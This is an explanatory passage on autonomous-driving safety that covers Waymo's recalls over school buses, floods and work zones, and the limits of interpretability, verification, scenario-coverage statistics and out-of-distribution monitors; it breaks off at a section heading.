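On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its left side, past the extended stop arm, while children were getting off on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and thought similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

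Waymo traced the behaviour to two parts of its software. One was a long-standing feature that keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The other was a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus it was waiting for, and the car drove on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this problem before the prediction method changed. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

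Waymo finished installing the correction on 17 November 2025 and said it believed its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after the update (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). By late January the district had documented 23 incidents in total, and it asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were in use (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026).

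At least one of the later incidents involved a human error. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles. The software was right to stop, but it needed help to interpret a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms in clear weather.

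Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the regulator found most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025. The total number is not public. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

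The correction may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The faulty version had been in wide use for about two months, whereas almost a year passed between the correction and the new inquiry. A lower rate over the longer period could still produce more incidents, particularly if the fleet drove more or if schools watched it more closely. Judging the effect would require the number of encounters with stopped school buses before and after the update. The incidents do show that the update didn't eliminate the behaviour, whatever its remaining causes.

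### Floods and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reports that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car responded wrongly to a hazard it had detected, as in the run where TransFuser++ recognised a vehicle across the road and planned to keep going, but the two failures may have had different causes.

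As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted its operational design domain rather than teaching the car to stop. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. Such a restriction works only if someone can predict where the dangerous situation will arise. That is often possible for floods, because forecasts and maps of low-lying roads exist, but not for a sofa in the lane.

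On 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs six times and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed freeway lane and into the construction zone. The earlier measures evidently did not cover this way of entering. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and returned to the freeways from 25 June. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries from the incidents in either month. No published figures show whether the new software has worked.

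Programming a car to stop whenever it is unsure would not remove the problem. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that during a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at intersections without working traffic lights and blocked other vehicles. Stopping is the right response to a flooded road but hazardous at a busy intersection, so even a general fallback has to take account of the situation.

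### Did missing training data cause the recalls?

Waymo's reports do not show what happens in situations absent from the training data. The company attributes the school-bus fault to a change in how its software predicts other road users, and its researchers do train large networks for prediction. But it does not state whether the method that changed was learned, or that its data lacked stopped school buses. Its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, according to its chief safety officer, so the general situation was hardly new. Lung and Carlson report that Waymo and the Austin school district discussed collecting data on different light patterns at a meeting in December, which is the closest thing to a hint of a data gap.

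Waymo says that in the freeway incidents the software may have given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A learned perception module could account for the failure to recognise the zone. But engineers can also set priorities between hazards by hand, and a badly chosen priority would produce the same behaviour even with perfect training data. The report on flooded roads gives no reason for the decision to drive on.

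The school-bus case illustrates a risk that has little to do with rare situations. A change to one part of the software altered how the car behaved in a situation that another part had previously handled without this fault. Test results for one version therefore don't automatically apply to the next, whether the new prediction method was a retrained network or ordinary software.

Waymo could investigate the causes with Fail2Drive's method. It could reconstruct an incident in simulation, replace one component at a time with an earlier version, and change one feature of the scene at a time, such as the pattern of the bus's lights or the spacing of the cones. If a learned component proved responsible, the company could search its training data for similar scenes, add examples and repeat the test. If the fault disappeared after Waymo added the relevant examples, but not after it added the same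 amount of other data, that would be strong evidence that the original data lacked something the function needed.

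## Why does inspecting the network not settle the question?

Suppose a fleet has recorded thousands of scenes in which something blocks the lane, and the obstacle is always a traffic cone or a vehicle. The rules "avoid cones and vehicles" and "avoid occupied space" fit these recordings equally well. A function that has learned either rule has the same training error, and it gets the same test score because the held-out recordings come from the same fleet and contain the same kinds of obstacle. The rules differ only when something else lies in the lane, such as a mattress, which a car following the first rule would hit and a car following the second would steer round.

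### Why the weights do not state the rule

A function with only two weights shows how training can lead to one rule or the other. Let *C* be 1 if a cone or vehicle is in the lane and 0 otherwise, and let *S* be 1 if anything solid is in the lane and 0 otherwise. The function computes *aC* + *bS* and outputs "avoid" if the result exceeds 1/2. In the recordings *C* and *S* are always equal, so any weights with *a* + *b* = 1 fit perfectly. For a mattress, *C* is 0 and *S* is 1, so the result is *b*.

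Gradient descent changes *a* and *b* by the same amount at every step because their inputs are always the same. The difference between them therefore keeps its random starting value, and more recordings of cones would not change that. The car hits the mattress if *a* started out larger, because *b* then ends up below 1/2, and avoids it if *b* started out larger.

Anyone can read the rule from *b* here, because *S* has a label. A camera network receives pixel values, and its inner units have no labels. An engineer may find a unit that responds to every cone and car in the recordings, but it could be responding to their outlines, their colours or the road surface they hide. To find out which, the engineer has to show the network something else and watch the response. The weights determine the output for every possible image, but the engineer lacks a shorter description of that behaviour that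 people could check.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for systems of yes-or-no variables. If two rules fit all the observations but disagree about what happens when someone changes the scene, no method that learns from observations alone can guarantee the right answer, no matter how many observations it has. The researchers also trained networks on 60,000 images of three digits whose ink colour tracked digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out images, but when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers disagreed with the digits' shapes on 26 per cent of the edits, as often as a rule based on colour would.

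### Equal scores, different functions

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many functions that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained the same image classifier on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. On ordinary test images, average accuracy was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

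They repeated the test with 30 versions of a larger network that had first been trained on a much bigger image collection. Average accuracy on pixelated images rose to 55.5 per cent, and the standard deviation between seeds fell to 0.8 points, but it was still 1.9 points on low-contrast images.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a misleading cue improves prediction. The copycat problem is such a case, because repeating the last action can lower the prediction error, so training favours it each time the network is retrained. In the mattress example neither rule predicts better, so retraining could change which one the network learns.

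Later work in medicine has found similar effects. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, and that having a group of models abstain when its members disagree reduces arbitrary predictions. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to call one model better than another. A driving developer could likewise train several networks and treat disagreement as a warning, but if all of them have learned "avoid cones and vehicles", they will all classify the lane with the mattress as clear.

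### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The simplest method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then colours the pixels accordingly. Bojarski and colleagues applied a related method to PilotNet, NVIDIA's early steering network, in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017). The maps highlighted lane markings, road edges and other cars. There is good evidence that the network used those regions, because shifting only the highlighted pixels sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image.

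Some saliency maps do not depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaces the trained weights with random ones, and the other compares the network's map with that of a network trained on shuffled labels. A map that explains the trained network should change in both cases. Simple gradient maps did, but some popular methods produced nearly the same map anyway because they mostly traced the edges in the image.

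Even a map that passes testing cannot show which of the two rules the network follows. A cone is also occupied space, so the map would highlight it under either rule. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes a method by Hinns and colleagues that compares such explanations across models from the same training procedure. Differences between the maps would show that the models use different cues, but models with identical maps could still follow different rules. An engineer could make a map for an image of a mattress, but would already have the network's output for that image.

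### Probing the internal values

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one fact from a network's internal values while the network's weights stay fixed. If the probe works on new scenes, that information is present in the network.

Jeon and colleagues probed an imitation network, a reinforcement-learning network and SMART, a model that predicts the paths of several vehicles. They divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, and trained probes on the networks' internal values to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. They also trained probes on the raw inputs, because if those probes did equally well, the results would not show what the network had computed. The internal values generally gave better predictions, although the signal for a vehicle about to collide became clear only in the last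 second.

They then tested whether these predictions influence the plan. They altered the internal values for one vehicle so that the network represented it as heading for a different square, and used a second probe to read the network's plan for its own car. The plan changed as intended in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation network, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning network and 40 of 64 for SMART. The imitation network usually changed its route when the new prediction required it (20 of 23 cases), but seldom sped up when it should have (4 of 15).

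These interventions are stronger evidence than a probe alone because they show that changing one part of the network affects another. But the researchers only read the new plans with a probe and did not have the car drive them. A simpler behavioural test, removing every other vehicle from the scene, exposed a weakness more directly. The networks left the road more often, although an empty road should be easier.

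Information that a probe can read may also have little effect on the driving. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that writes a short explanation and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. They built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle was in the lane. Given a scene with an obstacle and one without, a probe would score the first higher 99.8 per cent of the time. Yet in the obstacle scenes, 58.1 per cent of the model's planned paths ran into the obstacle.

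Some of those obstacles may have been too close for the car to stop, so the closed-loop tests are more informative. In 24 reconstructed drives, Alpamayo-1.5 had to brake to avoid a car that stopped ahead, and it hit that car in 13. Cercola and colleagues then added a term to the planning process that pushed the path away from the obstacle, without changing any weights, and the collisions disappeared. The model could therefore represent the obstacle and produce a braking path, but its representation of the obstacle had too little influence on the path it planned. In a separate test on recorded drives, removing the record of the car's own recent motion changed the model's planned progress along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

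The probe is a learned function, so the two-rule problem applies to it too. If the only objects in its training scenes are cones and vehicles, its success does not show whether it detects "cone or vehicle" or "occupied space". Cercola and colleagues used six kinds of object, and a probe-based version of their correction worked well at new sites. However, they describe reliable detection in a different visual setting as an open problem.

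### Written reasoning

Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model, which combines camera images, text and driving in one network. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents this approach as a route to generalisable driving in the long tail of rare situations. The text gives a reason for the driving in plain words, but it may not reveal the rule the model follows. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, and the path does not depend on the text. In those models, the text may only explain the action after the fact.

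Where the planner does receive the text, researchers can edit it and see how the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images fixed and changed the meaning of the text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". They then subtracted the change in path caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning, and divided the result by the effect of blanking the cameras.

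For Alpamayo-1.5, editing the text had 14 to 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. This is larger than it sounds, because blanking the cameras is a drastic change, and the most effective edit moved the end of the path by about two metres. For two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the text's meaning had an average effect of about 3 per cent, compared with about 16 per cent for deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler. These two models depended more on the presence of normal text than on its meaning.

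Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited text matched the path. When Alpamayo-1.5's text described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes. This may understate the agreement, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, even though changing the meaning of the text hardly affected its driving. Text and path can evidently agree without one causing the other, probably because both depend on the same images and route instructions.

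Other experiments support the view that the connection between a model's written reasoning and its planned driving is weak. Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle eight metres ahead from lengthwise to sideways. The share of Alpamayo-1.5's explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the text. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), removing the written reasoning lowered planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's motion and route lowered them a lot.

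In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better did not reliably plan better paths for the changed scenes, although 13 models are too few to rule out a modest correlation.

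More faithful text explanations would help engineers investigate individual decisions, but they would not reveal which rule the network had learned, because "a vehicle is blocking the lane, so I am stopping" is correct under either rule.

### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a network's output has some property for every input in a defined set. A common choice is the set of all images close to a known image *x*₀:

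for every *x* in which no pixel value differs from *x*₀ by more than ε, the steering command differs from the original by at most τ

One method calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit can take for inputs in the set. If the final range stays within the limit, the property holds for every input in the set. If it doesn't, the property may still hold, because the calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones. Exact methods avoid this problem but become very slow for large networks.

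Such a proof covers far more images than any test could. If an image has a million pixel values and each may change by up to two brightness levels up or down, the set contains 5^1,000,000 images. But if *x*₀ shows an empty lane, none of them shows a clearly visible mattress, because adding one would change thousands of pixels by much more than two levels. The proof would cover slight noise or a small change in exposure, but not a new traffic situation.

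To verify the network for all images with an obstacle in the lane, engineers would need a mathematical definition of which arrangements of pixels show an obstacle, and nobody has one. Verification is more useful when the inputs are a few meaningful numbers. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved properties of small networks for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose inputs were quantities such as distance, speed and heading. If a planner receives a list of objects, engineers could in principle prove similar properties for every position and size of an obstacle. The proof would apply to the mattress if the perception module put it on the list.

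The method of Khanzadeh and colleagues gives a different kind of guarantee. It starts with a set of candidate rules, repeatedly makes a change for which they predict different responses, and discards those whose predictions are wrong. In the digit experiment, an average of 13.6 edits per image was enough to certify how the network would respond to every permitted edit up to a set size. The certificate is valid only if the correct rule was among the candidates. When a network bypassed an internal unit that all the candidates relied on, certificates covering changes to that unit could be wrong without warning, and 20 further random edits refuted 69 per cent of them. A developer of a driving system would have the same problem if the network followed a rule that nobody had listed.

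### Human drivers are opaque too

One reasonable objection is that requiring a readable rule from a network seems inconsistent when society licenses human drivers without inspecting their brains. Drivers also give unreliable accounts of why they acted as they did, and a practical test may last only forty minutes and include no unusual hazards, such as a mattress in the road.

Opacity alone is no reason to keep a network off the road, as the reply says. But a short test is enough for people only because the examiner can assume so much about them. Nearly every adult candidate can recognise a solid object they have never seen on a road, understands a raised hand and wants to avoid a crash. People develop these traits long before they learn to drive, and decades of accident records show how those who have them and pass the test go on to drive. The test mainly checks what differs between candidates,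 such as control of the car and knowledge of the rules.

We can't assume that a network with a good test score has the other abilities that people share. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that PlanT's perfect score at construction sites depended on the cones. A learner who says that the car ahead has stopped will almost always brake, but Alpamayo-1.5 often contained the equivalent information and drove on. Training on large collections of images and text may give networks some of these shared abilities, but developers have to demonstrate this for driving, since such training did not protect SimLingo on Fail2Drive's changed routes.

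The comparison doesn't always favour people. Human drivers get tired, drink and look at their phones. Developers can also test a network on a million simulated scenes, or repeat one scene exactly with a single object changed, which no examiner can do with a human candidate. Such tests can check some of what an examiner takes for granted in a person, but only for the kinds of scene that someone has thought to include.

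## Can one tell whether a situation is covered by the data?

Before release, developers want to know what share of future traffic will resemble nothing in their recordings. Statistics can help them estimate this, provided that someone has first divided traffic into classes. While the car is driving, a monitor has to check whether the data covers each input, within a fraction of a second so that the car has time to respond. This is harder, because the monitor has to detect situations of which it may have no examples.

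### Sorting traffic into classes

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) distinguish three levels of scenario description in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in on a motorway". A logical scenario adds the quantities that can vary, with their ranges and distributions. A concrete scenario gives each quantity a value, such as a gap of 12 metres at 100 km/h. Cars encounter only concrete scenarios, and there is no limit to how many exist, so any measure of coverage has to group them.

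Experts can define the groups by hand, either as types such as "lane change" or "emergency braking", or as combinations of tags for weather, road and road users. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, object that tags depend heavily on expert knowledge and cannot reveal a kind of scenario that nobody wrote a tag for. A clustering algorithm can instead group recordings by similarity, but its groups may not match anything a person would recognise. Whichever method developers use, *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) requires a classification that arguably covers the whole space of scenarios, or reasons for leaving parts of it out.

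In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) distinguish between how well the collected scenarios cover the operational design domain and how well they cover the driving data they come from. If a fleet has never driven in snow, its scenarios can cover everything in its recordings and still include none of the snowy scenarios in its domain.

Combinatorial coverage measures how many combinations of attribute values occur at least once in the data. With ten attributes of five values each, there are 1,125 possible pairs of values, 15,000 triples and 9,765,625 full combinations. A single scene contains 45 pairs and 120 triples, so a fleet can record most pairs quickly while nearly all the full combinations are still missing. Data that covers every pair can still lack an important combination of three values. For example, the recordings might show a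 child on a dry road at night, a child on a wet road by day, and a wet road at night with nobody on it. They would then contain every pair of "child", "wet" and "night", but never all three together.

This measure treats a combination as covered after one example, however common or dangerous that combination is. A developer who has recorded 98 per cent of all triples therefore doesn't know what share of future scenes will be new.

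### Estimating the share still unseen

An estimator named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing answers that question with a single division:

estimated share of future scenes in unseen classes = *f*₁ / *n*

where *n* is the number of recorded scenes and *f*₁ is the number of classes that occur exactly once among them. If 10,000 scenes include 150 such classes, about 1.5 per cent of future scenes should belong to a class that the fleet has not yet recorded. At twenty seconds per scene, the car would meet one every 22 minutes.

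This works because the class of each of the 10,000 scenes also occurs among the other 9,999, unless it occurred only once. The classes of 150 scenes occurred only once, so any of those scenes would have been new if it had come last. The chance that the next scene is new is therefore about 150 in 10,000.

The estimate is fairly accurate for such a simple method. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its expected squared error is at most about 0.62/*n*, whatever the distribution. For 10,000 scenes, the typical error is therefore at most 0.8 percentage points. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) use a search algorithm to find estimators tailored to a given sample. These reduced the squared error by roughly another fifth in their experiments.

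All of this assumes that the scenes are independent draws from one distribution, but successive video frames are not independent. At ten frames a second, a strange situation that lasts twenty seconds fills 200 frames, so its class no longer counts as having occurred only once. A developer who counts frames instead of separate scenes could therefore get an estimate close to zero from the same drives. The estimate also applies only to the traffic that the recordings sample, so one based entirely on recordings from Singapore can't be used for Boston.

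The choice of classes affects the estimate even more. If a developer puts all 10,000 scenes in one class called "driving", no class occurs exactly once and the estimate is zero. If the developer puts each scene in its own class, every class occurs exactly once and the estimate is 100 per cent.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show in *Blind-Spot Mass* how much this matters with real data, though their data come from body-worn motion sensors rather than cars. They measure the share of cases in classes with fewer than a chosen number of examples, since one example is rarely enough to learn from. When they described 1,533 five-second recordings by activity alone, they found 14 classes. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised the number to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The share of cases in classes with too few examples rose too. With an even finer description of their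 wearable data, about 95 per cent of cases fell into classes with fewer than five examples.

Ideally, a class would contain only scenes that the driving function handles in the same way. Nobody can check this in advance for a black box. In Gao and colleagues' tests, even a slightly different start to the same turn could change the outcome.

### When is a list of scenario types complete?

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, look for a point at which developers can stop collecting. They treat the problem like that of a collector who buys random picture cards until the set is complete, known as the coupon collector's problem. Their method has four steps:

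1. Count how often each known scenario type occurs in the recordings.
2. Add an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen frequency *p*, and scale the other frequencies down to make room for it.
3. Simulate random draws until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times to find how many scenes are enough in, say, 99 per cent of the runs.
4. If the fleet has recorded more scenes than that without finding a new type, declare the list complete for types at least as common as *p*.

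In their worked example, the fleet has 50,000 scenes of 45 motorway types. For *p* = 0.0001 and 99 per cent confidence, the simulation requires 46,561 scenes, so the list passes. For *p* = 0.00001 it requires 512,982, so collection has to continue. The frequencies of the 45 types are invented, as are those in two of the other three examples.

When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the known ones, we can get nearly the same answer from the chance of missing a type of frequency *p* in *n* scenes, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls below 1 per cent once *n* exceeds about 4.6/*p*, or 46,000 scenes for *p* = 0.0001.

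Strictly, the result means that a type this common would have turned up with 99 per cent probability. Hauer and colleagues interpret it as a 99 per cent probability that no unseen type this common exists, which is a stronger claim. They also warn that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains.

A list can also pass while missing a noticeable share of traffic. Suppose a thousand types each occur once in 100,000 scenes. Together they make up 1 per cent of traffic, but a sample of 50,000 scenes will miss about 607 of them on average. About 0.6 per cent of future scenes will then belong to unseen types, although each of these types is rarer than one in 10,000. The Good-Turing estimate would detect the gap, because about 303 of the types would occur exactly once in the sample, and 303/50,000 is 0.6 per cent.

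Roßberg and colleagues applied the coupon-collector method to drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They used a neural network to sort three-second scenes with up to nine vehicles into categories. They then calculated how many scenes a complete dataset would need at 95 per cent confidence, with *p* = 0.001. Their training set had 9,841 scenes.

| Categories in use | Scenes needed | Are 9,841 enough? |
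|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | Yes |
| 128 | 29,986 | No |
| 253 | 35,773 | No |

The same recordings therefore pass or fail depending on how finely the network sorts them. The jump probably comes from known categories that are almost empty. A category with a single scene out of 9,841 has an estimated frequency of about 0.0001, and waiting for it to appear takes about 29,500 scenes. Finer sorting made the scenes within a category more alike, but Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable way to choose the best number of categories. They also balanced the data to make lane keeping, left lane changes and right lane changes about equally frequent, so their frequencies in the data differ from those on the road.

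*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) measures how far the mix of scenarios in a test suite differs from the mix in the intended traffic. Because nobody knows the traffic mix exactly, it reports the difference as an interval. This is more honest than declaring a list of scenarios complete, but the interval still depends on how the scenarios are described.

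### How a monitor scores an input

Out-of-distribution detection means checking whether each input could plausibly have come from the same distribution as the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to illustrate three cases that a detector might have to catch. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the domain but may appear in too few training images. The network may also have failed to learn a sign despite having enough images of it. Comparing inputs with the training data can't reveal this third case, because the sign looks just like its training images.

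Most monitors calculate a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the network's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class. This is unreliable because the probabilities must add up to 1 even if no class fits. A network that knows only cars, pedestrians and cones may give a mattress a 91 per cent probability of being a car. The energy score uses the raw outputs from which the network calculates these probabilities. Raw outputs of 12, 9 and 9 give the same 91 per cent as 3, 0 and 0, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the outputs. The energy score also depends on their overall size, so it differs between the two cases.

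Other monitors measure distance in feature space, where each input is a list of the network's internal values, *z*. The Mahalanobis distance compares *z* with the average μ of the training examples in a class:

distance = √((*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ))

Σ describes how much the training values vary and how they vary together, so a deviation counts more in a direction where the training examples hardly differ. If the network represents a mattress much like bare asphalt, that similarity both keeps the car from braking and makes the distance too small to trigger the monitor.

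A third method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar inputs well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one. A fourth method runs several networks and measures how much they disagree. This method fails if they have all learned the same wrong rule.

### How often a monitor is wrong

A monitor can raise a false alarm for a familiar input or miss an unfamiliar one, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity* (De Candido, 2023) gives an idea of how well unfamiliar data can be detected in favourable conditions. De Candido compared the German motorway recordings that Roßberg and colleagues used with an American collection called NGSIM. Switching datasets reduced the accuracy of networks that predict lane changes by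 up to 70 per cent. A classifier trained to tell the two collections apart was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but it did no better than guessing when both samples came from the same collection.

With equal numbers of scenes from each collection, accuracy above 90 per cent means the false-alarm rate and the miss rate average less than 10 per cent. But this classifier was trained on examples from both collections, whereas a monitor in a car usually has no examples of the situations it is supposed to catch.

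Even error rates of this size would make most alarms false in use if unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose a monitor judges each twenty-second scene once, misses 10 per cent of unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of familiar ones. If 150 scenes in 10,000 are unfamiliar, it raises 135 correct alarms and about 490 false ones. The car would have a false alarm about every seven minutes, and only about one alarm in five would be correct. If only one scene in a thousand is unfamiliar, fewer than one alarm in fifty would be correct.

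### Unusual inputs and dangerous ones

A correct alarm may be useless, because the monitor measures how unusual an input is, not how dangerous. In Fail2Drive, most irrelevant novelties did not affect the models' driving, and the models often braked correctly for zebras. De Candido uses large reconstruction errors to detect lane changes, which are among the most ordinary events on a motorway. Sometimes the car itself makes the input unusual. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred cameras, loose sensor mountings and software written for Celsius that receives Fahrenheit.

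Familiar-looking scenes can be dangerous too. Fail2Drive's photograph of a road on a wall resembles the training images because it shows a road, and a construction site without cones is a plainer version of a familiar scene. Pal and colleagues add that a system may trigger few alarms even when it has too few examples of a rare situation, because that situation can resemble common ones.

Location matters as well as appearance. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) quotes an early definition of a corner case that requires both an unpredictable object and a relevant location. A sofa on the pavement and a sofa in the lane may be equally rare in the recordings, but only the one in the lane requires the car to do anything. A useful monitor would therefore have to estimate whether the function's plan is likely to be wrong, and novelty is only a rough proxy for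 that.

### What no monitor can learn from recordings alone

Two mathematical limits apply to every score, however good the network that calculates it. The first concerns inputs that both a familiar and an unfamiliar situation can produce. At 150 metres, a grey mattress and a patch of new asphalt may give exactly the same few pixels. The monitor has to give both the same verdict. If it accepts the pixels, it misses the mattress, and if it rejects them, it raises a false alarm for the asphalt. Adding this up over all inputs gives

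false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ overlap

The overlap is the amount of probability that the two distributions have in common. It ranges from 0, when no input can come from both, to 1, when the distributions are identical. With an overlap of 0.2, a monitor that limits false alarms to 5 per cent must miss at least 15 per cent of the unfamiliar inputs.

The second limit applies even without any overlap. A monitor must accept many images that it has never seen, since even an ordinary left turn will not match any recording pixel for pixel. Two cities could therefore produce identical recordings but differ in their normal traffic. In one, lorries with mirrored rear doors are part of that traffic, but the fleet has not met one yet. In the other there are none, so the first to arrive is a new element. A monitor trained on these recordings will classify the lorry the same way in both cities and be wrong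 in one of them. More data makes such coincidences rarer, but no finite set of recordings rules them out.

Engineers can detect unfamiliar inputs once they assume something about how these differ from familiar ones, for example that the two are at least a certain distance apart in feature space. Tests with unfamiliar objects can support this assumption for the kinds of object that someone thought to test.

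### Estimating reliability in the current situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, ask a more modest question. Instead of judging whether an input is new, they estimate how reliable a component is in each situation on a predefined list. Engineers divide the operational design domain by conditions such as weather and time of day, then count the component's successes *r* and failures *s* in each situation. Without prior knowledge, the estimates are

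expected success rate = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

If the car can't identify its situation with certainty, it divides the evidence among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if the probability is 0.8 for fog and 0.2 for clear weather, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for fog and 0.2 to the count for clear weather.

In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates came close to the true rates after 5,000 rounds, with more uncertainty for the rarer situations. Herd and colleagues then tested YOLOv12, a network that detects objects in single images, on 10,000 held-out images from the driving dataset BDD100K. These are the results for people:

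| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

A car sees the same person in many successive images, so these rates do not mean that it would overlook a third of all pedestrians. But the overall figure hides how far the rate falls in fog. The estimate for fog is based on only 22 people, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 10 to 44 per cent. Even the top of that range is well below the rate in clear daylight. However, the calculation treats the 22 people as independent. If several of them stood in the same picture, as they may have, the true range is wider.

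Mislabelled weather can make the estimate too optimistic. If 22 clear-day cases with the usual detection rate were labelled foggy, the estimate for fog would rise from 25 to about 44 per cent. Herd and colleagues also point out that the number of situations multiplies with every added condition, that old evidence never loses weight even if performance changes, and that the method counts missing a distant pedestrian the same as missing a near one.

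CUBICS suits recognisable conditions such as fog. A developer could use its table to decide whether to exclude foggy dusk from the operational design domain or collect more data on it. Herd and colleagues state that it cannot identify scenarios that nobody has encountered or conceived, so it can't serve as a novelty detector. A mattress in the road on a sunny afternoon would fall under "clear, daytime", for which the table would show thousands of observations and hardly any uncertainty.

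### What the car can do after an alarm

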